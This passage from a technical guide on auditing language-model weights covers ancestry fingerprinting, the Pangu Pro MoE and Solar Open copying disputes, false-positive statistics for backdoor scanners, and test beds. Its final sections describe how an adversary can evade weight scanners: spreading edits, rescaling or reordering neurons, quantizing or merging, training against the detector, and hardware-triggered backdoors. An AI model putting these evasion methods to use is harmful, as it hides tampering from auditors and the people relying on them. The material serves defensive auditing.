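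For each Nemotron model, they used Cisco's five weight scores to find the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184. Qwen models made up 12.0 per cent of the catalogue:

| Documented origin | Nemotron models | Average share of Qwen among the 15 nearest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 20.9% | 7–33% |
| NVIDIA's own | 9 | 11.9% | 7–33% |
| Llama | 6 | 0.0% | 0–0% |

The averages are in the order expected from the documented origins, and shuffling the labels almost never produced so strong a pattern (probability 0.00001). VAIL's method, which runs the models and compares their responses to fixed inputs, gave the same order in a separate catalogue of 1,159 models (28.1, 20.4 and 3.9 per cent). These results are good evidence that the fingerprints reflect ancestry.

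It is much weaker evidence about any single model. Nemotron models built on Qwen and those built on NVIDIA's own weights both had between one and five Qwen models among their 15 nearest neighbours, so an auditor who found three could not tell which group a model belonged to. One reason the Qwen-based models don't have more Qwen neighbours may be that the catalogue's 22 Nemotron models built on Qwen count as NVIDIA models when they appear as neighbours.

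Chang and colleagues also warn that similarity can come from shared data, tokenizers, architecture or training goals. To establish that one model descends from another, Cisco's own rules require official documentation that names the parent and the method, verification of the checkpoints, or an authoritative third-party analysis. Statistical similarity between weights is never enough.

### How similar unrelated models look

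An auditor can't interpret a similarity score without knowing the scores of unrelated models. *SELF* (2025) computes a distance between fingerprints based on singular values and eigenvalues. Models related to Qwen2.5-7B or Llama2-7B were less than 21 units from the original, and ten unrelated models were more than 34 units away. This gap makes it easy to choose a threshold, but only for models like those tested.

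Other scores are high for almost any pair of models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models' internal activations on the same inputs, and several fingerprinting methods use it. *FNF* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.91 between ChatGLM2-6B and Llama3-8B, which are clearly unrelated. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) shows that the score depends heavily on the numbers of inputs and dimensions. One popular method uses 200 inputs, and with that many, two models with 4,096 dimensions would have a CKA of about $4096/(4096+200)$, or 0.95, even if their activations were purely random. A corrected version of the score removes this bias.

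Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, replace the similarity score with a probability. Their method, MDIR, takes the embedding vectors of all the tokens that two models share and finds the rotation that best maps one set onto the other. It then looks for the reordering of the $n$ dimensions that comes closest to this rotation. The agreement between the two, $c$, equals $n$ if they are identical. If the models are unrelated, the rotation should be random, and the chance of finding a reordering that agrees so well is at most about

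$$p \approx n!\; e^{-c^2/2}$$

The factor $n!$, the number of possible reorderings, corrects for choosing the best one, just as an owner has to correct for trying a watermark key on many layers.

Zhang and Goldstein tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B after replacing its embedding matrix with a new one trained for a different tokenizer. The model has $n = 896$ dimensions, so the agreement must exceed about 102 before the probability $p$ falls below one. After 1.64 billion tokens of training, the agreement was 94.5, and the test found no match. After 3.28 billion, it was 179.6, and $p$ was $10^{-4750}$. The rest of the network had apparently forced the new embedding into the old model's coordinates. On LeaFBench, a public benchmark of related and unrelated models, MDIR classified every pair correctly.

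A figure like $10^{-4750}$ depends on the assumption that unrelated models differ by a completely random rotation. Zhang and Goldstein checked this by training four small models, using two random starting points and two datasets. Only models with the same starting point matched. The method counts them as related even though neither descends from the other, so a match doesn't show who copied whom.

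### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

Huawei released the weights of its language model Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Soon afterwards, a group calling itself HonestAGI published the paper by Yoon and colleagues on GitHub, accusing Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many alternative feed-forward parts and uses only a few of them for each token. A developer can create such a model by copying an ordinary model's weights and training further, which is called upcycling.

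The accusers computed the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's query matrix, which gives a curve across the layers. They did the same for the key, value and output matrices, put every curve on a common scale and calculated the correlation between the two models' curves. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9.

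Unrelated models therefore score far above zero on this measure. A model has only a few dozen layers, and any two curves that rise steadily from the first layer to the last have a correlation close to 1. The statistic also measures only the overall size of the weights. If somebody replaced every weight in Qwen with a new random number but kept each matrix's standard deviation, the result would still correlate perfectly with the original.

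The accusers showed that known descendants score highly. The curves for a Llama model barely changed when NVIDIA fine-tuned it, and Qwen1.5-MoE kept much of the pattern of the smaller model Alibaba upcycled to make it. They also found that Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had very similar curves for their feed-forward matrices.

HonestAGI's GitHub page later disappeared, but a user called sweetsky123 uploaded a copy. The page also compares the models' normalisation weights, activations and biases, which are constants added to the queries, keys and values. These biases were distinctive of Qwen models up to version 2.5, as most other open models no longer had them. Their presence in Pangu could mean that Huawei copied only the design, but that makes the close match between the two curves harder to explain. These comparisons mostly use the same kind of layer-by-layer curve, so they share its weaknesses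 and aren't independent confirmation. The page also mentions messages from supposed whistleblowers at Huawei but says they can't be verified.

Huawei denied the accusation on 5 July. Its Noah's Ark Lab said it had developed the model in-house and trained it from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips, The Decoder reports. The lab acknowledged using other developers' open-source code and said it had followed the applicable standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Reusing code would not explain similar weights, but a lab can reuse code without copying weights.

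Later tests of the statistic gave mixed results. In Zhang and Goldstein's comparison on LeaFBench, it classified 99.6 per cent of pairs correctly. But *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that it also gave high values to models of independent origin. The results may differ because each test included different unrelated models. Because of this disagreement, 0.927 can't be converted into a probability of copying. A February 2026 version of Zhang and Goldstein's paper still lists Pangu Pro MoE among models "of unclear origin".

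The accusation is good reason to investigate but does not establish that Huawei copied Qwen. Both models' weights are public, so an auditor could compare the token vectors directly with a method such as MDIR, which works even when the tokenizers differ. Early checkpoints and training logs could show whether Huawei started from random weights.

### Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air

On 1 January 2026, Seok-hyun Ko, head of the South Korean company Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Solar's developer, Upstage, was one of five teams in a government project to build independent Korean models. Each team had to train its model from scratch, and one team was about to be eliminated.

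Ko's evidence was the cosine similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights. These weights belong to the rescaling steps before the attention and feed-forward parts, and each weight multiplies one dimension of the residual stream. The original analysis gave a similarity of 0.99, while Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* mentions 96.8 per cent in certain sections.

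Such a number would be extraordinary for ordinary weight matrices, whose entries are spread around zero. But LayerNorm weights start at 1 and are mostly still positive after training. Suppose two lists of 4,096 numbers both have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, but are otherwise random. Their cosine is about $1/(1+0.1^2)$, or 0.99, because their shared average is much larger than the variation around it. Subtracting each list's own average first turns the cosine into the Pearson correlation, which would be close to zero for these two lists.

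Sionic AI made this correction itself. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* compares the disputed pair with INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and with Microsoft's independently developed Phi-3.5-MoE. These are the results for the layer in which each pair had the highest cosine:

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | fine-tune | 1.00 | 1.00 |
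| Solar and GLM | disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By either measure, Solar was no closer to GLM than Phi was. When Sionic AI compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM, the average cosine was 0.95 for layers in the same position and 0.94 for the rest, so nothing suggested that the two models' layers corresponded. INTELLECT-3 shows that fine-tuning would have left a clear trace of GLM. More than 90 per cent of the LayerNorm weights in its first three layers had changed, but so slightly that their correlation with GLM's remained close to 1.

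At Upstage's public briefing on 2 January, chief executive Sung Hoon Kim called the high cosine similarity a statistical illusion and presented training logs and checkpoints, Digital Today reports. Kim also compared the tokenizers. Solar's vocabulary has 196,000 tokens, of which about 80,000, or 41 per cent, also appear in the other model's, whereas tokenizers from the same family usually share more than 70 per cent. Upstage had used some open-source code from Hugging Face to help others run the model, and it corrected the licence notice.

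Ko had compared only the LayerNorm weights, which make up about 0.0004 per cent of Solar. Kim said this showed that the other 99.9996 per cent was completely different from other models. That argument was weaker than Kim's others, because Ko hadn't examined those weights and the comparison couldn't show whether they differed. Sionic AI likewise concludes that LayerNorm weights alone can't decide whether one model derives from another.

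The training records were more useful because they covered the whole model. A series of checkpoints that starts from random weights and leads to the released model is direct evidence of training from scratch, provided outsiders can confirm that the last checkpoint matches the release. Digital Today reported that Ko apologised after the briefing for causing "unnecessary confusion and controversy".

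## Setting the threshold and measuring false positives on clean models

Sionic AI found a cosine similarity of 0.99 between two unrelated models, the same value that had looked like proof of copying in the Solar Open dispute. A score from any weight scanner can mislead in the same way if nobody has checked how high clean models score. To check this, the auditor should first collect clean and tampered models and set some aside for a final test. The auditor then uses the rest to choose the threshold, the score above which the scanner flags a model. Once the threshold is fixed, the auditor runs the scanner on the models set aside and reports the false positive and false negative rates, with a range of uncertainty for each.

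Security researchers often skip parts of this process. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) checked published papers for ten common mistakes and found each one in 17 to 90 per cent of the papers. In a survey of the papers' authors, 77 per cent agreed that work in the field often ignores how rare real attacks are, and 69 per cent agreed that it often relies on unrepresentative samples.

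### Choosing the clean models

The clean models need to resemble the ones the auditor will scan. For a public hub, that means models of several families and sizes, plus fine-tunes, quantized copies, merges and models altered to stop them refusing requests. Tanveer found that the number of very small weights can differ enormously between families. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that quantization can alter weights in ways that imitate or hide a backdoor's traces. TrojAI was a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, which paid several teams to develop backdoor detectors and tested them on thousands of models.

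Models with their refusals removed are a hard case for spectral scanners. The usual method finds a unit vector $r$ in the residual stream whose direction is active when the model refuses. It then removes that direction from each matrix $W$ that writes to the stream, replacing $W$ with $W - r r^\top W$. The change has only one nonzero singular value, so it is as concentrated as the simplest possible backdoor. Uploaders usually advertise this edit. An auditor should decide before the test whether flagging such a model counts as a false alarm.

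Auditors can also train clean models themselves. FriendliAI lists an adapter that its developer trained with the same settings and hardware as a group of poisoned adapters, but without poisoned examples. But such controls all follow one training recipe, so they can't replace a varied set of clean models.

The auditor should report a false-positive rate for each kind of clean model. Suppose a scanner flags none of 270 ordinary fine-tunes but 15 of 30 models with their refusals removed. The overall rate is 5 per cent, but the rate is zero for the ordinary fine-tunes and 50 per cent for the models with their refusals removed.

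### How anyone knows that a clean model is clean

Nobody can be certain that a model is clean, because that label depends on evidence about where the model came from. Even a signed hash doesn't rule out tampering by an insider. An auditor who trains a model from scratch can rule out edited weights, but perhaps not poisoned data. Reese and colleagues point out that researchers have already poisoned data collected from the web, and that modern training sets are too large for anyone to check every sample.

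The main argument for treating models taken at random from a hub as clean is that tampering is rare. If one model in 1,000 has been tampered with, a sample of 300 has a 26 per cent chance of including at least one tampered model. Correctly flagging one such model in the final test would add only a third of a percentage point to the measured false-positive rate, but its presence can do much more harm when the auditor is choosing the threshold.

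Removing a model from the clean set requires evidence independent of the scanner, such as a trigger that reliably produces a harmful command. If the auditor removed every model the scanner flagged, the measured false-positive rate would be zero for any scanner.

Some untampered models also behave as if they had a backdoor. The TrojAI teams found that a model can learn a false shortcut from ordinary training data, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker might exploit it like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans" and say that false positives remained a problem throughout the programme. For a scanner meant to detect tampering, a flag on such a model is a false positive, even if the weakness is worth fixing.

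### Keeping the final test separate

A developer who adjusts a scanner after every false alarm will eventually see few false alarms on those models, but the scanner may still raise many on others. TrojAI guarded against this by dividing most of its collections into three sets. Teams received the training models, and the evaluators kept the test models on their own computers. Teams could submit a new detector about every 12 hours and learn from its score, so the evaluators also kept a third, holdout set to check whether teams had gradually fitted their detectors to the test models.

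They found no sign of that, but several detectors overfit the training models. In one round of image classifiers, a team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. Its fifth submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden sets.

A random split is not enough when the collection contains closely related models, a weakness of the Lazarus test. All versions of one base model should go on the same side of the split.

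Even a properly separated test applies only to models similar to those tested. One TrojAI method used a simple classifier trained directly on the weights, with a new classifier for each round. Its AUC was 0.96 in one round of object detectors and 0.52 in another, which is hardly better than guessing.

### Choosing the threshold

Here are invented scores for 20 clean and 10 tampered models:

| Models | Scores |
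|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.3, 2.5, 2.6, 2.8, 3.1, 3.4, 3.9, 4.6, 5.8 |
| Tampered | 2.4, 3.3, 4.1, 4.8, 5.3, 5.9, 6.5, 7.2, 8.0, 9.4 |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more tampered models:

| Flag if the score is above | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 25% |
| 4 | 80% | 10% |
| 5 | 60% | 5% |
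| 6 | 40% | 0% |

The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Someone about to give a single model access to passwords might choose 3, because missing a backdoor would be worse than investigating one false alarm. A hub with millions of models could not investigate a quarter of them.

These scores have a high AUC, 0.92, but any threshold that flags no clean models misses at least half of the tampered ones. TrojAI adopted AUC as its main measure because its previous measure penalised early detectors for poorly calibrated probabilities, even when they ranked models well. That was reasonable for a competition, but an auditor also needs the false-positive and false-negative rates at the threshold they will use.

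An auditor can set a threshold using only clean models. If a new clean model comes from the same population as the $n$ clean models used for tuning, the chance that it scores higher than all of them is $1/(n+1)$. Setting the threshold at the highest of the 20 clean scores, 5.8, therefore gives an expected false-positive rate of 1 in 21, or 4.8 per cent, even though the observed rate on those 20 is zero. Reaching 1 per cent in this way takes 99 clean models, and reaching 0.1 per cent takes 999.

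This method is very sensitive to mislabelled models. If the clean set mistakenly included the tampered model that scored 8.0, the threshold would rise from 5.8 to 8.0, and the scanner would catch one of the other nine tampered models, down from four.

### Many neurons in one model

A scanner that tests every neuron has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly flags one healthy neuron in a million, and a model has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons, or 442,368 in total. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean model is

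$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{442{,}368} \approx 0.36$$

The scanner would flag about 36 per cent of clean models. If it tested only the last layer, it would flag 1.2 per cent.

To bring the false positive rate for the whole model down to 1 per cent, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one neuron in 44 million. If neuron scores followed a normal distribution, raising the threshold from 4.8 to 5.5 standard deviations would be enough. Real models have more extreme neurons than a normal distribution predicts, so an auditor shouldn't rely on the 5.5 figure.

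The independence assumption is doubtful too, because unusual neurons may occur together. If false alarms always came in groups of ten, the scanner would flag only about 4 per cent of clean models at the same error rate per neuron.

A simpler approach, which avoids both assumptions, is to record the highest neuron score in each clean model and set the threshold using those maxima. Each maximum already reflects how many neurons the model has and how they are related. Since larger models tend to have higher maxima, the clean set has to include models of the sizes the auditor will scan.

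Running several scanners on one model also raises the overall false-positive rate. Five independent scanners, each with a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, would together flag 9.6 per cent of clean models.

### What a small test can show

Tanveer's scanner gave none of 17 clean models the verdict "backdoored". If its true false-positive rate were $f$, the chance of that result would be $(1-f)^{17}$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

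$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/17} \approx 0.16$$

A scanner that wrongly flags about one clean model in six could therefore have passed this test. The false positive rate could be even higher, because the one-in-six limit assumes that the models were new to the scanner, and Tanveer had used them to design the verdict rule.

The same calculation gives the number of clean models an auditor needs:

| Clean models tested, with no false alarms | Highest plausible false-positive rate |
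|---|---|
| 17 | 16% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a scanner raises no false alarms on a set of clean models, dividing 3 by the number of models gives nearly the exact 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its false positive rate, except in the smallest tests. Showing at that confidence level that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 clean models if there are no false alarms, and 473 if there is one.

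When there are some false alarms, the textbook formula for a 95 per cent interval is the measured rate $\hat{p}$ plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, explain why it fails in small samples. If there are no errors, the interval has no width at all, which wrongly implies certainty. In their simulations, even with 100 observations, intervals that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

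$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Zeng and colleagues flagged 3 of 31 clean checkpoints, or 9.7 per cent. The standard formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval gives −0.7 to 20.1 per cent, but a false positive rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this and runs from 3.3 to 24.9 per cent. For their detection rate of 32 out of 35, the Wilson interval runs from 77.6 to 97.0 per cent.

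Another common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws random samples from the results. It can't help when there are no false alarms, because every sample drawn from 17 correct results contains only correct results. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against the bootstrap for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, and wrote a statistics program that reports nothing for fewer than 15 items.

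All these intervals treat the models as independent, but closely related models are not. If 100 clean models consist of ten fine-tunes of each of ten base models, and the scanner's mistakes depend only on the base model, the test contains only ten independent cases. With no false alarms, the false-positive rate could then plausibly be as high as 26 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for 100 unrelated models. The correct upper limit will usually be between these figures, so the cautious choice is to count each group of close relatives as one model. Bowyer and colleagues similarly point out that ordinary intervals are too narrow when test questions share a text.

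### How many flags are real

Suppose 10 of the 10,000 models on a small hub contain planted neurons, and a scanner performs as the Lazarus detector did in its test. It will flag about 9 of the 10 tampered models (91.4 per cent). It will also flag about 969 of the 9,990 clean models (9.7 per cent), so fewer than one in a hundred of its flags will be correct.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of models that have been tampered with, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

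$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

With the same scanner, this share depends heavily on how common tampering is:

| Tampered models among those scanned | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 1% | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

The first row is close to the mix of models in the test by Zeng and colleagues, and the last row is the small hub. Nobody knows what share of models on public hubs have planted neurons, but it is probably well below 0.1 per cent.

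In 2000, Stefan Axelsson showed that a network intrusion detector needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful, because almost all activity is innocent. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers still don't appreciate how low it has to be. Most machine-learning detectors wrongly flagged around one harmless event in 100, and the rare exceptions flagged one in 1,000. Even at one in 1,000, slightly more than half of the flags on the small hub would be false.

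For half of the flags to be correct, the scanner's false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09 per cent. Demonstrating that would require testing about 3,300 unrelated clean models without a single false alarm, over 100 times as many as Zeng and colleagues tested.

### Public test beds

An auditor can use published models for some of the tests. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) published 91 fine-tuned language models for testing *BAIT*, their backdoor scanner, which runs the model it checks. A file in the collection states whether each model has a backdoor and, if so, its type, trigger and intended response. The collection includes the original models, so auditors can also use it to test scanners that subtract a reference.

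The collection lacks variety. Its Hugging Face page, NoahShen's *BAIT-ModelZoo*, lists only three original models, two from the Llama family and one from Mistral, and two sets of instruction-following examples. Even if all 91 models were clean and unrelated, a false-positive rate of up to 3.2 per cent would still be plausible after a scan with no false alarms. Some are backdoored and many are closely related, so the real limit is higher. The paper reports tests on 153 models with eight architectures, more than the public collection contains.

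TrojAI produced far more models, 19,264 in total, and about half have backdoors. They include image classifiers, game-playing agents and malware detectors, so the collection is useful for studying whether a method works in different settings. However, only 194, or 1 per cent, are in its sets of large language models, and the biggest of these have nine billion parameters.

Some of those sets are tiny. *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes a round with two public models, both poisoned, and refers participants to Hugging Face for clean ones. The hidden test had 12 versions of Llama 2, six of them clean. A detector that correctly passed all six could still have a false-positive rate of up to 39 per cent.

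TrojAI also selected its models in ways that could make detectors look better than they are. In that round, every backdoor had to work more than 95 per cent of the time. Reese and colleagues later tried the four best detectors, each with an AUC of 1.0, on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. The evaluators also tried to make their models accurate and hard to fool, partly to prevent false alarms. Models on a public hub aren't held to that standard, so a scanner may raise more false alarms there.

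LayerFault is a very different test bed, made up of 399 small artificial model repositories on Hugging Face. Many contain a specific problem that a security tool should find, such as a damaged file or a suspicious change to the weights. Others are negative controls, harmless files that a particular rule should not flag. For example, LayerFault's *near-miss-shell-curl-doc* contains documentation that mentions a command for downloading and running a script. Flagging it would be a false positive, because the documentation only describes the command and does not try to run it.

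The repositories for testing weight scanners include models with a small change spread over many weights, a change concentrated in a few weights, or a single unusual embedding, as well as an unrelated model. The expected verdict for LayerFault's clean control, *weights-clean-base-control*, is "pass". Another control, *tiny-weight-backdoor-base*, also has clean weights, but a scanner should warn that its configuration names custom code. LayerFault notes that its own scanner may not yet detect every problem it lists.

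These files are useful for checking that a scanner reads its input correctly and that an update hasn't broken a rule, but they are too small for setting a statistical threshold or estimating a false-positive rate for real models. The clean control has 128 parameters, while one reading vector of a single neuron in an eight-billion-parameter model typically has 4,096.

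## What an adversary who knows the scanner can change

Detection rates measured on public test beds mostly reflect attacks that were not designed to evade the scanner. An adaptive adversary knows the scanner and designs the tampering to pass it. Some of these evasions stop working once the defender changes what the scanner measures, but no complete defense exists against others.

### Avoiding the pattern or thinning it out

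The simplest evasion is to tamper in a way that doesn't produce the signature. A fingerprint of the file's structure can't reveal a poisoned fine-tune, because fine-tuning leaves the structure unchanged. Learned detectors can also fail on tampering unlike what they were trained on, even when the attacker isn't trying to evade them. PEFTGuard's accuracy fell from 99.4 to 82.0 per cent on attacks missing from its training data, and Z-PEFT did worse than guessing on one unfamiliar type of adapter.

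A defender can run several scanners that look for different patterns, but their false positives add up. If a trusted reference model exists, comparing the file with it is better, because any tampering with the weights must change some of them. The defender then has to separate harmful changes from harmless ones, but doesn't need to guess the attacker's method in advance.

An attacker can also keep the pattern but spread it over so many weights that none looks unusual. Spreading the earlier seven-row edit evenly over all 12,288 gate rows would move each row by only 2.4 per cent, so a list of individual rows would show no outliers.

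Singular values can still reveal such a change if it pushes all the rows in one direction. The change would have a singular value of about 2.65, in units of a row's length. If an ordinary fine-tune also moved every row by 0.5 per cent, but in random, independent directions, the largest singular value of its changes would be about 0.014, or about 190 times smaller. Real fine-tunes have strong directions of their own, so the actual difference is much smaller. The attacker's change can also be weaker, especially if the attacker poisons only a few training examples.

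### Different weights, same function

Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, so an attacker can disguise a file without affecting the model's behaviour. A single neuron is enough to show this. Multiplying $w_{\text{in}}$ by a positive number $c$ and dividing $w_{\text{out}}$ by $c$ doesn't change what the neuron adds to the residual stream, because the two factors cancel:

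$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(c\,w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,\frac{w_{\text{out}}}{c} = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

Suppose the gate score is 4, the input score is 2 and $w_{\text{out}}$ is (0.5, −1). Swish of 4 is about 3.93, so the activation is 3.93 × 2 = 7.86 and the neuron adds (3.93, −7.86). With $c = 10$, the input score is 20, the activation is 78.6 and the output vector is (0.05, −0.1), so the neuron still adds (3.93, −7.86). An adversary can't rescale the gate vector this way, because Swish is not proportional to its input. Doubling a gate score of 1 raises the result from 0.73 to 1.76, while a proportional function would give 1.46.

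The order of the neurons doesn't matter either, because the layer simply adds up their contributions. If a second neuron adds (1, 2), the total is (4.93, −5.86) whichever neuron comes first in the file. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, express this for a whole layer. In the notation used here, if $P$ is a matrix that reorders the neurons and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, then

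$$W_{\text{out}}P^\top\big[\text{Swish}(PW_{\text{gate}}x) \odot (PW_{\text{in}}x)\big] = W_{\text{out}}\big[\text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot (W_{\text{in}}x)\big]$$

because $P^\top$ puts the neurons back in their original order.

*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) lists a third kind of rewriting, which uses invertible matrices. In its simplest form, attention compares two positions, $x$ and $y$, through the dot product $(W_q x) \cdot (W_k y)$, where $W_q$ and $W_k$ are the query and key matrices. Replacing these with $M^\top W_q$ and $M^{-1} W_k$, for any invertible matrix $M$, leaves every dot product unchanged. Many current models also rotate the queries and keys according to their positions in the text, so only some choices of $M$ work for them.

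Rescaling, like reordering, can ruin a comparison with a reference model, since multiplying a row by ten registers as a change of 900 per cent. If an attacker rescales or reorders a whole layer, the auditor can tell that the file has changed but not which neurons matter. In *SELF*, reordering greatly altered the query and key weights but barely affected the model's behaviour, changing the logits by only about 0.00008 through rounding. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, reordering clearly reduced the similarity score of a method that compares weights directly, especially when it affected the dimensions of the residual stream.

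### Standard forms and invariants

A defender can undo such a disguise by converting both models to a standard form before comparing them. For a single neuron, one possible rule is to divide $w_{\text{out}}$ by its length and multiply $w_{\text{in}}$ by that length. In the example, the original $w_{\text{out}}$, (0.5, −1), has length 1.118, so the original $w_{\text{in}}$ is multiplied by 1.118. The disguised $w_{\text{out}}$ has length 0.1118, and multiplying the tenfold $w_{\text{in}}$ by this gives the same result. An attacker could also reverse the signs of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ together, so a further rule can fix their signs.

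The order of the neurons is harder to standardise. Sorting them by length would work for exact copies, but a little fine-tuning could swap neighbours in the list. Matching each neuron with its closest counterpart in the other model is safer. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) applies this approach to watermarks. It identifies neurons by their outputs on specially chosen inputs, then restores the order that the owner's key requires.

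Zhu and colleagues propose two tests for whether two models are related. The first gives an exact probability that two models with independent random starting weights would look so alike. Among 210 pairs of models with the Llama 2 architecture, it correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including pairs in which one model had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. But an attacker can defeat it by reordering the neurons after fine-tuning, because it relies on their order. The second test addresses this by matching the two models' neurons before checking whether the models agree. It doesn't give an exact probability, although its results for 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much as exact probabilities would be. For every related pair tested, the result was almost zero, even after the researchers had retrained entire layers from scratch.

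A scanner can instead measure only invariants, quantities that the rewriting cannot alter. A matrix's singular values don't depend on the order of its rows or columns. Rescaling individual rows does change them, but it doesn't change the three-projection sum in the Lazarus detector. For attention, a scanner can use the product $W_q^\top W_k$ instead of the separate matrices. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026), the similarity between each of three models and its rewritten copy stayed at 1 after both rescaling and reordering, while a direct comparison of weights deteriorated substantially.

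An attacker can also disguise a model's structure. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) showed that adding redundant neurons could make watermark checks fail without changing a network's outputs. In *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed how to reverse this. The added neurons must cancel out or duplicate one another everywhere the network uses them, or its outputs would change. Their tool, CANON, runs the network on a few inputs to find these regularities, then removes the redundancy. It made the watermark readable again in every test. But the tests used image networks, and CANON stops at attention and LayerNorm steps, so it would need further work for language models.

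Rewriting weights on this scale is itself suspicious, because ordinary fine-tuning does not reorder neurons. But it doesn't prove tampering, since a careful distributor might shuffle a model's neurons to destroy hidden data.

### Fine-tuning, quantizing or merging afterwards

An attacker who tampers with a model can then fine-tune, quantize or merge it, which can make the tampering much harder to detect. Rounding weights to 4 bits can hide a merged adapter, and averaging several models shrinks each one's edit. Uploaders do the same things for honest reasons, so these changes don't look suspicious.

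The extra steps can also weaken the backdoor, so an attacker has to check that it still works. Theory suggests this is not always much of an obstacle. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that any neural network has an equivalent of similar size that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, leaves unchanged. However, an auditor could easily detect such a model by running one training step and seeing that no weight had changed.

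The best defense is to scan both before and after these steps. A hub that quantizes models can scan the originals, and a company can ask its supplier for the weights from before merging. If the auditor has only the final file, the clean models used to set the threshold should have gone through the same processing.

### Training against the detector

A published detector lets an attacker compute the score of a tampered model before uploading it. The attacker can discard versions that score too high or include the score in the training objective. A logistic regression is especially exposed because its learned weights reveal how much each feature counts.

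Developers of weight scanners seldom measure how much detection they would lose to an attacker who knows the scanner. Zeng and colleagues, for example, tested their detector only on the family of edits it was designed to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a theoretical example of the problem for another defence, which adds random noise to each input so that a slight alteration can no longer trigger a backdoor. This is guaranteed to work if the defender knows how large the alteration can be. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare a backdoor that needs a larger alteration than the guarantee covers.

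Retraining a detector on models that evaded it helps until the attacker adapts again. Detection lasts longer if it relies on features the attack can't do without. One example is the product of the lengths of a planted neuron's three vectors, which has a guaranteed minimum. An attacker can lower the product by weakening the neuron, which makes the backdoor less reliable, or by spreading its function across many neurons, which leaves more of them to find. If a feature merely happened to differ between the clean and tampered training examples, an attacker can change it without these drawbacks.

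### Behaviour that depends on something outside the weights

Some attacks don't need to change the weights, as Mir2k's malicious chat templates showed. A scanner that reads only weights receives the same input before and after somebody replaces a template, so it must give the same verdict and can't detect the attack better than chance.

An attacker can also make a backdoor activate only on specific hardware. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports that the same Qwen checkpoint and prompt opened the calculator on a MacBook but produced an ordinary greeting on an NVIDIA server. The attacker did alter the weights in this case, so a weight scanner might find some trace, but an auditor who tested the model only on the server would not see the harmful behaviour.

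To counter these changes, the auditor should audit everything that determines the model's behaviour. The auditor should record hashes of the template, configuration and tokenizer as well as the weights, note the version of the software that runs the model, and test the model on the kind of hardware it will be deployed on.

### The undetectability theorems of 2022

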